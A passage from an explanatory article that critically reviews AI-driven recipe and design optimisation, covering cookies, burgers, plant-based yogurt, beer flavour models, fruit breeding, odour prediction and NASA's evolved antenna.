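The best-rated California cookie had slightly more sugar than the best-rated Pittsburgh one, and it still contained cayenne. The California bakeries also refrigerated their dough overnight, and cayenne tasted much hotter after a long rest, so the two cookies may have been closer in heat than their measured ingredients would indicate. The low sugar seems the more reliable finding, since the best-rated cookie in each place had less than half as much as the control. The California model's best recipe had 90 grams of sugar, the lowest amount the team allowed, and might have had less without that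 limit.

The team has other explanations for the differences. The tasters were different people, and a lunchtime dessert is a different occasion from an announced experiment among colleagues. Whatever their cause, the differences made the Pittsburgh data less useful in California. The program reused those data by *transfer learning*, keeping the model from the earlier stages and fitting a new Gaussian process to the differences between that model's predictions and the new scores. This works best when the old and new tasters have similar preferences, and here they agreed less than the team had expected.

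Tasters within Pittsburgh also disagreed about cayenne, and the optimiser's objective was an average rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six tasters in ten rate a hot cookie two points above the control and the other four rate it one point below, for an average of 0.8 points above. The hot cookie would beat a plain one that all ten rate 0.7 points above the control, even though four of them like the hot cookie less than the control. Kochanski and colleagues call the averaging a limitation of their design and suggest making different cookies for different people.

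Tasters compared the best-rated Pittsburgh cookie directly with a standard one. It contained cayenne, so it must date from the days when they had a freshly baked plain cookie beside it. But the paper doesn't give the margin, and it doesn't report a second tasting of the same recipe or any tasting against the Toll House recipe.

Later in 2017 the team tried the method with Jeanette Harris, who runs a gluten-free bakery in Pittsburgh. *The makings of a smart cookie* (Golovin, 2017) describes two months of work and 59 test batches. People chose the ingredients. According to *Think Your Grandma's Cookie Recipe Is The Best?*, a report by the public radio station WESA, Harris wanted a chocolate chip cookie with cardamom. She fixed the amounts of some ingredients, including the sugar, and let the program vary others, including the cardamom. The final recipe used two teaspoons of cardamom for a dozen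 cookies. Harris told the station that her experience would have led her to think this was far too much, and that she tried it only because the AI told her to.

It's rare to have a specialist on record saying she would have rejected the winning design. The evidence that it tastes good is weaker, consisting mainly of Harris's opinion and her decision to sell the cookie that December. Neither account includes scores.

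The cookie team found it hard to get useful scores. A rating scale needs enough steps to be expressive, but few enough that different people use them in the same way. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, cite the cookie study on this difficulty and replace scores with comparisons. A taster compares each new sample with the one just before it and answers "better", "worse" or "no difference". The model assumes that the taster notices only differences above some threshold, and it estimates that threshold from the answers. The program can then avoid comparing two samples that will probably taste the same. In computer tests, the method clearly beat earlier ones once 10 to 20% of the answers were "no difference". Erarslan's team also used it on a machine that makes extruded food, where tasters have to judge each sample while it is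 warm and can't go back to an earlier one.

### A blind test against the Big Mac

A Stanford burger study includes the kind of direct comparison that the cookie work mostly lacks. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) trained a generative model on 2,216 human recipes. The model wrote a million new ones, which the team scored for environmental impact, nutrition and palatability. They estimated palatability from how popular a combination of ingredients is in existing recipes. People tasted the burgers only after this scoring, when 101 people in a restaurant tried five of the new burgers and a Big Mac without knowing which was which.

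Two burgers chosen for taste each scored 5.8 for flavour, against 5.4 for the Big Mac, and one of them also scored higher for overall liking, by 5.7 to 5.3. These differences were statistically significant. A mushroom burger with a far lower environmental impact scored 4.8 for overall liking, and a bean burger chosen for nutrition scored 3.8, both significantly worse than the Big Mac.

The model produced burger recipes that people liked slightly better than the Big Mac, but the test doesn't show whether it found anything a cook would have missed. Tasters described one of the winning burgers as fatty much more often than the Big Mac (40% against 12%), and as meaty and moist more often too, so it may simply have been richer. Plenty of cooks can probably beat a Big Mac in a blind tasting, and the test included no burger by a chef working to the same brief.

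### Seven ingredients out of 88,000

Thomas and colleagues did include a human competitor. In their method, Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization, an expert (a person or a language model) chooses which ingredients can vary, and Bayesian optimisation then sets the amounts. For the yogurt, the expert was a language-model agent sold by Proxy Foods AI, a formulation company that employs seven of the paper's twelve authors. The agent picked seven ingredients to vary from a catalogue of about 88,000 and wrote a starting recipe. FoodBev Media's *AI-powered research improves sensory performance of plant-based dairy products* reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has accepted the paper.

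A trained panel of five people scored each yogurt from 0 to 15 on consistency, creaminess, tanginess and uniformity. Each attribute had a target taken from the profile the team wanted, and a formula turned the four scores into one *utility*:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ (1 − |sⱼ(x) − tⱼ| / 15)

Here m is the number of attributes, sⱼ(x) is the panel's score for recipe x on attribute j, and tⱼ is the target score for that attribute. A perfect match gives 1. The formula measures only how closely a recipe matches the target profile, and the panel didn't record enjoyment.

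The targets were 12, 5, 5 and 13, and the starting recipe scored 5, 3, 10 and 13. It missed by 7, 2, 5 and 0 points, a total of 14 out of a nominal 60, so its utility was 1 − 14/60, or 0.767. Each point missed on an attribute lowers utility by about 0.017. With these targets, the worst possible yogurt would score 0.25 rather than 0.

Thomas and colleagues split whatever shortfall remains at the end of a search into two parts:

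f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f(x_S)] + [f(x_S) − f(x̂)]

In this equation, x* is the best possible recipe from the whole catalogue, x_S is the best recipe that uses only the expert's chosen ingredients, and x̂ is the recipe the search found. The first bracket is the *selection gap*, the score lost by leaving out useful ingredients. The second is the *optimisation gap*, the score lost by not finding the best amounts, and it is the only one that more testing can shrink. If the best possible yogurt scored 0.99, the best one from the seven ingredients scored 0.95 and the one the search found scored 0.90, the selection gap would be 0.04 and the optimisation gap 0.05.

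An expert who adds more ingredients makes a selection gap less likely but the search harder. Suppose a good recipe needs six particular ingredients and the expert includes each with a probability of 0.9. The chance of including all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If there are five such recipes with no ingredients in common, the chance of covering at least one rises to about 98%, so the method suits foods that cooks can make well in several ways. The expert must also leave out nearly everything else, because wrongly including just 1% of an 88,000-item catalogue would add 880 ingredients, far too many to tune in thirty tests.

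The team tested this on a mathematical function with six useful variables and 194 that have no effect. When a simulated expert identified 90% of the useful variables and wrongly included 1% of the useless ones, the search came close to the ideal result. When the expert identified 20% of the useful variables and wrongly included 10% of the useless ones, the search did worse than picking points at random.

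### What the panel found

In the yogurt campaign, the laboratory made ten batches of three recipes. The best utility rose from 0.767 to 0.992, a 29% improvement. On the panel's scale, the average distance from the target per attribute fell from 3.5 points to 0.13. The best yogurt, from the seventh batch, matched three targets exactly and missed the uniformity target by half a point.

Much of the improvement came before Bayesian optimisation began. The program spread the first two batches evenly over the permitted amounts, without a surrogate model, and the best of the first three recipes already scored 0.917, which accounted for two thirds of the total gain. Thomas and colleagues credit the agent's choice of ingredients for much of the gain. This is partly fair, but the starting recipe contained the same ingredients. The program changed only their amounts, within limits from the company's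 catalogue.

The surrogate model chose recipes from the third batch onwards, and the best score rose to 0.950 in the fourth batch and 0.983 in the sixth. The last rise, to 0.992, amounts to half a point on one attribute in a single tasting by five people. The optimizer's curse also applies to the best of thirty scores. It isn't obvious how much the surrogate model added, because random designs did surprisingly well in the fuel-assembly study. To find out, someone would have to make thirty evenly spread recipes and compare the best of them with this one. The team lists a control of that kind as a next step.

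The cottage cheese was harder to optimise, with nine ingredients and six attributes. Its utility rose from 0.761 to 0.956, a 26% improvement, after correcting for a small error in the weights. The published figures are 0.776 and 0.975, on a scale where a perfect score would have been 1.02 instead of 1. The evenly spread recipes accounted for a little over a third of the improvement. Sourness fell from 10 to its target of 6.5, and unwanted flavours fell from 7 to 1.5 against a target of zero.

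Dairy flavour reached only 5, against a target of 7. This could be a selection gap, meaning that none of the nine ingredients can supply more of that flavour. In that case, more tuning would not help, but a less obvious ingredient might, as NotCo says the pineapple and cabbage do in NotMilk. However, the best cottage cheese came from the last batch, so the search may just have stopped too early.

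### One food scientist

For the yogurt, the team also recruited a professional food scientist and chef. They chose someone who had never worked on plant-based dairy, so that the scientist couldn't reproduce a good recipe from memory. The scientist could read anything on the internet but saw none of the program's suggestions. Each of the two tasks took the scientist about 40 hours.

The first task was to develop a yogurt from scratch for the same four targets. The scientist made 29 attempts, abandoned 19 and sent ten for scoring. The best was attempt 28, with a utility of 0.850. In the second task the scientist started from the agent's recipe, as the program had, and could add or remove ingredients. Over ten rounds, with one recipe per round, the utility rose from 0.767 to 0.867. The scientist's best yogurts therefore missed their targets by an average of about two points per attribute, compared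 with 0.13 for the program.

In Food Ingredients First's *Open-source AI lab aims to close taste and texture gaps*, Thomas said the method had beaten a professional food scientist by 17% and described the gains from the two campaigns as improvements in "sensory satisfaction". The 17% is the ratio of 0.992 to 0.850, from one run of the program and one food scientist, who was new to the product. The panel measured closeness to a profile, not satisfaction. Thomas also said follow-up experiments were under way.

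In each task, the program had thirty recipes scored and the scientist had ten. Thomas and colleagues argue that this reflects a real difference in how the two work. The scientist could have prepared three recipes at a time but judged it infeasible, because each change depended on how the previous yogurt turned out. That is a reasonable defence, though testing more recipes also gave the program more chances of a lucky score.

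A more puzzling result is that the program's first batch, three recipes chosen without any model, beat all twenty of the scientist's scored yogurts. The lack of a Gaussian process therefore doesn't explain why the scientist did worse. Perhaps the scientist changed too little at a time, like the engineers in the etching task, or perhaps the limits from the catalogue ruled out many bad recipes in advance. A specialist in plant-based yogurt might well have known roughly how much starch to use. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only one participant.

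### Ordinary ingredients in different amounts

The final yogurt recipe doesn't look like a machine's invention. Both recipes below make a 630-gram batch.

| Ingredient | Starting recipe (g) | Best recipe (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut cream, sweetened | 340.00 | 311.92 |
| Water | 237.75 | 267.27 |
| Tapioca starch | 6.00 | 16.55 |
| Lemon juice | 20.00 | 14.05 |
| Nutritional yeast | 10.00 | 7.18 |
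| Soy protein isolate (fixed) | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Xanthan gum | 1.00 | 2.89 |
| Tricalcium phosphate (fixed) | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Salt | 7.00 | 1.89 |

The amounts of the two thickeners, tapioca starch and xanthan gum, nearly tripled. Lemon juice fell by 30% and salt by 73%. The panel had found the starting yogurt too thin and too sour, so a cook would probably have guessed the direction of the main changes. Their sizes are harder to guess because one ingredient can affect several attributes. For example, adding starch to fix the consistency may also change the creaminess.

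All of the measured improvement therefore came from proportions, so a recipe can improve a lot without looking unusual. The cookies also seem to show that an unusual ingredient need not improve a recipe much. Cayenne is their most memorable ingredient, but nobody published a test of the best cookie with and without it, and the recipe that the California model predicted would be best contained almost none.

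Most of the yogurts from the fourth batch onwards contained the maximum water and starch the team allowed, so an even better recipe may lie outside that range. The panel would have had trouble noticing the improvement, though, because the score was already 0.992.

### When should a language model hand over the search?

In the yogurt work, the language model chose the ingredients and had no further role. To find out when it is a good idea to limit the model in this way, Thomas and colleagues built FormulateBench, a set of 24 computer tasks. In each, a program mixes plant ingredients to match the nutritional profile of an animal product, such as sour cream. The computer scores each mixture by its distance from the target on eight nutrients, so no one tastes anything, but the team can add random noise to imitate an unreliable tasting panel.

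The team compared two approaches. In one, a language model proposed every recipe. In the other, the model picked up to nine ingredients and Bayesian optimisation set the amounts. Each approach had ten batches of three recipes. The table gives the average remaining distance from the target, where 1 is the distance of a typical random recipe and lower is better.

| Language model | Alone, no noise | With optimiser, no noise | Alone, noisy | With optimiser, noisy |
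|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Without noise, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon did about as well alone as with an optimiser. With noise, all three models did better on average when the optimiser chose the amounts, though the difference for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation over all the ingredients, with no language model, finished at 0.52 without noise and 0.70 with it.

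Nutrients add up, so the team could calculate the best possible mixture for any set of ingredients and measure exactly how much error came from the choice of ingredients and how much from their amounts. In the first recipe from each language model, wrong amounts caused more of the error than wrong ingredients (0.54 against 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.7). Optimisers are good at adjusting amounts, and after 20 tests most of the remaining error came from the choice of ingredients. Letting the language model add a couple more ingredients halfway through didn't help on average, because each addition also made the search harder.

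The best method also depends on the number of tests. When recipes were tested one at a time without noise, Claude Opus 4.7 alone was best on 14 of the 24 tasks after five tests. It was level with the combined method after ten tests, and the combined method was best on 18 tasks after twenty. Thomas and colleagues conclude that a language model should keep control when only a few tests are possible, when it optimises well and the measurements are nearly noise-free, or when its first recipe is already close. It should hand over control when it can name the right ingredients but not the amounts, and the measurements are noisy or a moderate number of tests is possible. If it chooses ingredients poorly, someone should revise the list or search the full set of ingredients.

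This rule is sensible for nutrients but less so for flavour, because ingredients interact in the mouth and their effects don't simply add together. The team has not yet had a human tasting panel compare the optimiser with a language model working alone.

The team also checked whether language models would hand over to Bayesian optimisation without being told to. Each of the three models could run code and had 20 noisy tests per task. None of them used Bayesian optimisation, even when the team told GPT-6.1 Sol that a standard library for it was available, and in 100 of the 168 runs they fitted no statistical model to their results. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to fix on whichever recipe had scored highest by luck and keep testing small variations of it. For now, developers have to program the handover themselves.

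## Can a model learn from existing products what would improve a flavour?

The cookie and yogurt teams had to make something new for every score they collected. A model trained on the thousands of opinions about products already on sale might learn what people like about a flavour before anyone makes a new batch. Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, tried this with 250 Belgian beers in 22 styles. They measured 226 chemical properties of each beer, including alcohol, protein, acidity and more than 200 flavour compounds. Most of the team worked at research institutes in Leuven, and some worked for the brewer AB InBev.

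The opinions came from two groups. The team chose 16 tasters from 30 volunteers for their sensitivity and consistency, trained them, and had them score the beers on 50 attributes, drinking from black glasses. It also collected about 180,000 reviews of the same beers from RateBeer, a website owned by AB InBev. The groups agreed fairly well on bitterness and sweetness but not on which beers were good. Their overall appreciation scores had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. RateBeer's users are mostly enthusiasts who prefer speciality beers to lager, and they know what they are drinking. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with a beer's price, compared with 0.19 for the panel's blind scores.

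### How well the models predicted liking

The team trained ten kinds of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. The measure of fit was R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a beer's actual score, ŷᵢ is its predicted score and ȳ is the average score. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average for every beer, and negative for anything worse. The table shows R² for five of the models across all the attributes they predicted.

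| Model | RateBeer scores | Trained panel's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Lasso regression | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Neural network | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Plain linear regression | −11.02 | −4.13 |

Plain linear regression fitted the 175 training beers perfectly but failed on new ones, because it had far more coefficients than there were beers to train on. Lasso, the method suggested in NotCo's patent application for choosing ingredients, avoids this by setting most of the coefficients to zero. It predicted RateBeer scores nearly as well as the best model.

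The winner, *gradient boosting*, adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts beers with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a litre contains more than 20 milligrams of some compound, and predicts one value for each resulting group. Suppose the average score is 3.5 and the beers above that threshold average 3.9. The first tree's correction for those beers is +0.4, but the model adds only part of it, say a quarter, which takes the prediction to 3.6. The next tree fits the errors that remain, and the process repeats:

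Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν hₘ(x)

Fₘ(x) is the prediction for beer x after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree and ν is the fraction of its correction that the model adds. A small ν makes it less likely that one odd beer will distort the result.

For overall appreciation alone, gradient boosting reached an R² of 0.67 on the reviewers' scores and 0.09 on the panel's. One likely reason for the gap is that the panel had only sixteen members, while each beer had 922 reviews on average, so individual quirks affected the panel's average scores more.

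The R² of 0.67 may also make the model look better than it is. Reviewers liked strong ales best and low-alcohol beers least, so a model can do well by inferring a beer's style from its chemistry. Adding the style as an input didn't help (R² was 0.66), probably, as the team says, because the chemical data already indicated it. A brewer who wants to improve a blond needs to know why people prefer one blond to another, and the model could be much worse at that.

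### Staleness and rotten cabbage

The team used *SHAP*, a method that divides each prediction among the model's inputs, to see which properties the model relied on. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, with invented numbers. Compared with an average beer, knowing a beer's ethyl acetate raises its predicted score by 0.4, knowing its lactic acid raises it by 0.1, and knowing both raises it by 0.7. If ethyl acetate is counted first, it contributes 0.4 and lactic acid contributes the remaining 0.3. If lactic acid is counted first, it contributes 0.1 and ethyl acetate contributes 0.6. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives ethyl acetate 0.5 and lactic acid 0.2. A property's importance is the average size of its contribution across all the beers.

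Ethyl acetate, a fruity compound that smells of solvent at high concentrations, ranked as the most important property. Alcohol was second, though Schreurs and colleagues think the very low scores of alcohol-free beers inflated its rank. Protein, which brewers rarely think of as a reason people like a beer, also ranked high. The strangest entries were ethyl phenyl acetate, which brewers associate with stale beer, and methanethiol, which smells of rotten cabbage at high concentrations. The model associated both with beers people liked.

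Only six of the fifteen most important properties were also among the fifteen most strongly correlated with liking. The team takes this as a reason to use richer models, and lactic acid supports the argument. Sour beers contain a lot of it and form a separate, well-liked cluster. A simple correlation misses that pattern, but a decision tree can separate the cluster with a single split.

Part of the mismatch could arise even if the model had found nothing new. When several compounds rise and fall together, gradient boosting tends to use the one with the largest effect and give little weight to the rest. If five esters (the fruity compounds that yeast makes) all correlate with liking and with each other, all five may appear on the list of correlations while only one appears on the model's list.

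The same tendency makes it risky to treat the model's main predictors as causes. The level of ethyl acetate has a correlation of 0.77 with total esters and 0.72 with alcohol, so its importance in the model may reflect their effects instead. Ethyl phenyl acetate could be a proxy for prenyl isobutyrate and ethyl benzoate. The team retrained its model 100 times and got nearly the same main predictors, but this doesn't show that they are causes, because a proxy that predicts well in one run will usually do so in others.

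### What the blind tests showed

The team therefore added compounds to real beers, starting with a blond that had scored poorly. According to the paper's results section, the mixture contained ethyl acetate, alcohol, lactic acid and ethyl phenyl acetate, plus three compounds that vary along with them: ethyl hexanoate, isoamyl acetate and glycerol. Trained tasters compared the altered beer with the original. They significantly preferred the altered beer and found it fuller, sweeter and more alcoholic. A second test without the added alcohol gave a similar result. In a third test, a mixture without alcohol improved a 0.0% beer.

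The tests had 20 or 13 tasters. A preference is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 15 of 20 or 11 of 13 tasters choose the same glass, so these were clear majorities in small groups. The panel had only sixteen members, so some people may have tasted twice in the tests with 20. If so, the answers were not fully independent, and the evidence is a bit weaker than the statistics imply.

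The model was trained on reviews by people who could see the label, and it could hardly predict the panel's own preferences. It is still a success that the panel liked the mixture the model led to. But Schreurs and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tested a mixture, they did not show that any single compound was the cause. Fruity esters and a little extra body might account for the whole effect.

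The two strangest compounds have even less support. Methanethiol wasn't in the mixture at all. Ethyl phenyl acetate may not have been either, because the methods section, which gives the supplier's catalogue numbers, instead lists phenethyl acetate, a different compound that smells of roses. The dose is also unclear. The results section puts it at the 95th percentile for blond beers, relative to alcohol content, but the methods section puts it at the average for the style. Raising the compounds to average levels is much less risky than raising them close to the top of the range.

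The comparison was also with the unaltered beer, not with one that a brewer had tried to improve. *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers* suggests that simpler methods can work too. The researchers took compounds whose levels correlated with liking and added them to the least-liked lager in the study, in the amounts found in the best-liked one. Of the consumers who compared the two versions, 67% preferred the altered beer, though its average liking score was only 5.7, against 5.5 for the unaltered one.

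### What would an optimiser do with this model?

When the Leuven team plotted predicted liking against the amount of each important compound, the curves levelled off but never fell. According to the model, adding more ethyl acetate does no harm once a beer has enough, but in reality too much makes beer smell of nail polish.

The curve goes flat because all the trees' thresholds lie within the range of the training beers. Above the highest threshold, every question in the trees has the same answer, so the prediction stops changing. Brewers rarely sell a beer with far too much of something, so the model had no examples of the damage that would make the curve turn down. A different kind of model wouldn't necessarily do better, since a straight line fitted to the same beers would keep rising for ever.

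A model trained on chemists' crystal-growing records underestimated how well unfamiliar conditions would work. The beer model makes the opposite error and predicts success for undrinkable beers, because brewers had already rejected the bad options before making the beers it was trained on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that no beer on sale has more than 40 milligrams of ethyl acetate per litre, that the model's last threshold is at 35, and that an optimiser may choose anything up to 400. Every amount from 35 to 400 gets the same top score. If the optimiser picks one of these amounts at random, about 99 picks in 100 will contain more ethyl acetate than any beer on sale. A high level of one compound wouldn't lead it to use less of another, because the highest predictions for pairs of important compounds came when both were high. Without other limits, the optimiser would probably design a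 beer with very high levels of solvent-smelling esters, acid and alcohol, as well as methanethiol, which smells of rotten cabbage, if that were on the list, and the model would rate no other beer higher.

A rule that breaks ties in favour of the smallest dose would prevent the worst of this, as would a cap at levels found in real beers. The team in effect used such a cap. Even then, little would stop the optimiser from raising the dose to the cap, and the best amount might be well below it. A search that used tasters' feedback could find that amount, because one bad batch would lower the predictions.

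### Alcohol-free drinks that taste alcoholic

The group's next target was the taste of alcohol. In BeverageDaily's *Will AI revolutionize how brewers create new beers?* (2024), Kevin Verstrepen, who leads the Leuven laboratory, described a mixture of natural aroma compounds that imitated it. Rogers's *Inside the quest to build the ultimate nonalcoholic beer* (2026) reports that he had since made an alcohol-free gin with a warming sensation. "The model gave us components that I wouldn't have thought about," Verstrepen said. Rogers guessed that the warmth came from chilli, but Verstrepen said it didn't and wouldn't elaborate.

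*Mit Pfeffer und Vitamin B3 schmeckt alkoholfreies Bier wie echtes* (Lenz, 2026) describes a study published in December 2026. The team analysed 174 beers from many countries, 38 of them alcohol-free, and trained tasters scored more than 80 attributes. Alcohol-free beers did worse mainly because they lacked body and an overall impression of alcohol. These two attributes explained about half of the differences in how much tasters liked a beer. Some alcohol-free beers still seemed fairly alcoholic, which suggested that other compounds could produce the impression. Two of the ingredients the group used were piperine, the pungent compound in black pepper, and nicotinic acid, a form of vitamin B3.

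Bambridge-Sutton (2026) reports in *Can AI make alcohol-free taste like alcohol?* that no single ingredient reproduced alcohol's flavour, body and warmth, so the team combined several. The beer mixture contained piperine, nicotinic acid, aroma compounds from fermentation, and glycerol and dextrin, which thicken a drink. Lenz reports that tasters did not find an alcohol-free lager with this mixture measurably less alcoholic than the same lager with 5% alcohol added.

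That is a good test of whether the mixture can replace alcohol, because both glasses held the same base beer. But not measuring a difference doesn't show that there is none, and tasters could still tell the imitation from a real lager and from a tripel, a strong Belgian ale. The mixture came closest to the original in a gin and tonic.

The result is also relevant to Rogers's earlier claim that, with the compounds from the 2024 study, people like an alcohol-free beer as much as a regular one. The 2024 test compared an alcohol-free beer only with itself, before and after the additions. For the alcohol-free version of its Negra Modelo, AB InBev has meanwhile used a yeast that makes very little alcohol instead, which Verstrepen's laboratory found by screening more than a thousand strains.

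### Tomatoes and blueberries

Fruit breeders have a similar problem, because they can grow thousands of seedlings but can't afford a tasting panel for each one. In *Metabolomic selection for enhanced fruit flavor*, Colantonio, Ferrão and colleagues measured the chemistry of many varieties of tomato and blueberry and trained models to predict how consumers would rate them. *The dissection of tomato flavor* summarises the results. The team tried 18 methods, and gradient boosting was again among the best. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.80 for sweetness and 0.69 for sourness in tomatoes, and 0.75 for sweetness and 0.87 for sourness in blueberries.

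*Volatiles*, the compounds that evaporate and reach the nose, explained 42% of the variation in how much people liked the tomatoes and 56% for the blueberries. Some volatiles, including the rose-scented 2-phenylethanol, seemed to make tomatoes taste sweeter. A breeder could therefore try to make a fruit taste sweeter by changing its smell, without increasing its sugar content.

Testing such a prediction takes longer than adding a few drops to a beer, because someone has to breed and grow the plant. For *Metabolomic phenotyping reveals the GxExS blind spot in berry fruit quality breeding* (2026), Pacheco-Ruiz, Postacchini and colleagues searched the literature from 2020 to 2026 and found no berry model of this kind tested in a fully independent breeding programme. The blueberry data come from one programme at the University of Florida, often from a single location and one or two seasons.

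Pacheco-Ruiz and colleagues trialled five strawberry varieties in several European countries. The growing site accounted for 31% of the variation in the fruit's chemistry, the variety for about 20%, and the interaction between the two for another 18%. One variety performed best in Poland and another in Germany and France. Linalool, a floral compound, stayed fairly steady across sites, but sucrose varied a great deal. A model that learns which plants are sweet in one field may therefore choose the wrong plants for another, even if it is right about what people enjoy. The researchers suggest that breeders first identify which compounds are stable across sites, then select mainly for those.

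### Predicting a smell from a molecule's structure

The beer and fruit models can only handle compounds that someone has measured in existing products. Predicting the smell of a molecule nobody has smelled requires a model that starts from the molecule's structure. This is hard because small changes in structure can have large effects on smell. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) makes no difference to a molecule's smell, and others in which it removes the smell entirely.

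In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a *graph neural network* on about 5,000 molecules that perfumery and flavour databases describe with words such as "creamy" or "grassy". The network treats a molecule as a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). It gives each atom a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring atoms, so that it reflects the atom's surroundings. The network then combines the lists into 256 numbers for the whole molecule and uses these to predict the odour words. The 256 numbers are the molecule's position on the *principal odor map*, where molecules that smell alike should be close together. The team tuned the network's settings with Vizier, the Google service that also chose the cookie recipes.

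For the main test, a panel of at least 15 trained people smelled 400 molecules that were new to the model and rated each on 55 odour words. The team excluded 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too faint or the sample was contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the model's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. An older type of model did so for 41%. The margin over the median panellist is small, but the model predicted each smell from the molecule's structure alone.

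A harder test used 41 sets of three molecules, chosen so that one pair would have similar structures and a different pair would smell alike. The newer model got half of these right, and the older type got 19%. The newer model did worst on musk, a smell shared by at least five quite different families of molecules.

Contaminated samples could easily lead someone searching for new aroma molecules to credit the wrong one. The team analysed 50 of the samples, and in 15 the smell came from a contaminant rather than the molecule on the label. For instance, the panel had described one new molecule as buttery, but the smell came from traces of diacetyl, a compound already well known for it.

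Other researchers have found the map useful for other species too. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* found that it predicted the responses of smell receptors, nerve cells and whole animals better than standard chemical descriptions did, using 16 datasets from nine species, including mosquitoes and mice. A graph neural network may be unnecessary for simpler questions. In *Odor-Sight*, older methods were about as accurate as one at telling molecules that smell from those that don't.

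In principle, a perfumer or flavour company could use the map as a surrogate model and search it for new ingredients. Google's *Digitizing Smell* (2022) anticipated "broad applications to flavor and fragrance". Lee, Mayhew and colleagues placed about 500,000 potential odorants on the map, most of which no one has made, and estimated that smelling them all would take their panel 70 person-years.

However, their panel smelled single molecules, not perfumes or foods designed with the map. A formula is a harder problem because compounds change each other's effects. Phenethyl acetate smells of roses on its own, but in the Leuven team's 250 beers its level was only weakly correlated with how floral the beer smelled.

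## Do strange-looking chips, antennas and structures work when they are built?

A strange antenna or circuit is easier to check than a strange flavour, because instruments can measure how well it works. A well-known early example is a small wire antenna that looked like a paper clip bent out of shape. NASA launched it on 22 March 2006 on the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission.

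### The antenna on NASA's ST5 satellites

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center found the antenna's shape by evolutionary search on a cluster of eighty PCs. A simulator scored each candidate, and the program used no learned model. In *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2004) single out two requirements as especially challenging in combination. The antenna had to send a *circularly polarised* wave, one whose electric field rotates as it travels, across a wide range of directions, and it had to work over a wide band of frequencies. With circular polarisation, the signal doesn't fade when the satellite turns about the line between it and the ground station.

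Hornby, Lohn and Linden describe two versions of the search, one that stored each antenna as a tree of building instructions and one that stored it as a list of numbers. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, adds that the two versions also scored antennas differently. The team built and tested the best antenna from each version, and both outperformed the one that the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand. The comparison was between built antennas, but it included only one human design, and another engineer might have done better.

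The first evolved antennas had four symmetrical arms. While they were going through qualification tests for flight, a change of launch vehicle meant that the satellites would fly in a much lower orbit, so the antenna needed a new specification (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna*). The team adjusted the scoring formula, ran the search again and arrived at an antenna made from a single wire. SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* reports that the redesign took less than a month, which is very quick for space hardware.

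JEM Engineering, which helped to develop the antenna, described it in Microwave Journal as lighter, cheaper and better than conventionally designed antennas. JEM had an interest in saying so, but the tests against the contractor's antenna support the claim about performance, at least for this mission.

### Replacing the simulator with a neural network

Chips that send and receive radio signals contain transistors and small metal structures that split, filter and combine the signals. At tens of gigahertz (tens of billions of cycles a second), the exact shape of these structures strongly affects what they do. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, argues that there is no reason to expect these familiar shapes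 to be close to the best possible.

Sengupta's group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a general version of their alternative in December 2024. They divide the area into square pixels, each either metal or bare. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes grids from 10 × 10 pixels, 200 micrometres on a side, to 25 × 25 pixels, 500 micrometres on a side. The smallest grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ layouts, or about 10³⁰, and the largest allows about 10¹⁸⁸.

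To choose between layouts, the program needs to know what each one does to a signal. Engineers describe this with *scattering parameters*. A structure has several ports where signals can enter or leave, and for each pair of ports

Sᵢⱼ = (wave leaving port i) / (wave entering port j)

The squared size of S₂₁ is the share of the power entering port 1 that comes out of port 2, and the squared size of S₁₁ is the share that bounces back. If the size of S₂₁ is 0.95 at some frequency, about 90% of the power gets through. An engineer can specify a filter by listing the values of S₂₁ and S₁₁ wanted at each frequency.

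A simulator can calculate these parameters for any layout by solving the equations of electromagnetism, but it is slow. The team simulated many layouts in advance and trained a *convolutional neural network*, a type of network designed for images, to predict the parameters and how the structure would radiate from a picture of the layout. They trained a separate network for each grid size.

The program used an evolutionary search. It generated 4,000 random layouts, and the network predicted the properties of each. A tournament then selected the layouts whose predicted properties were closest to the target. The program randomly changed these to produce another 4,000 and repeated the process.

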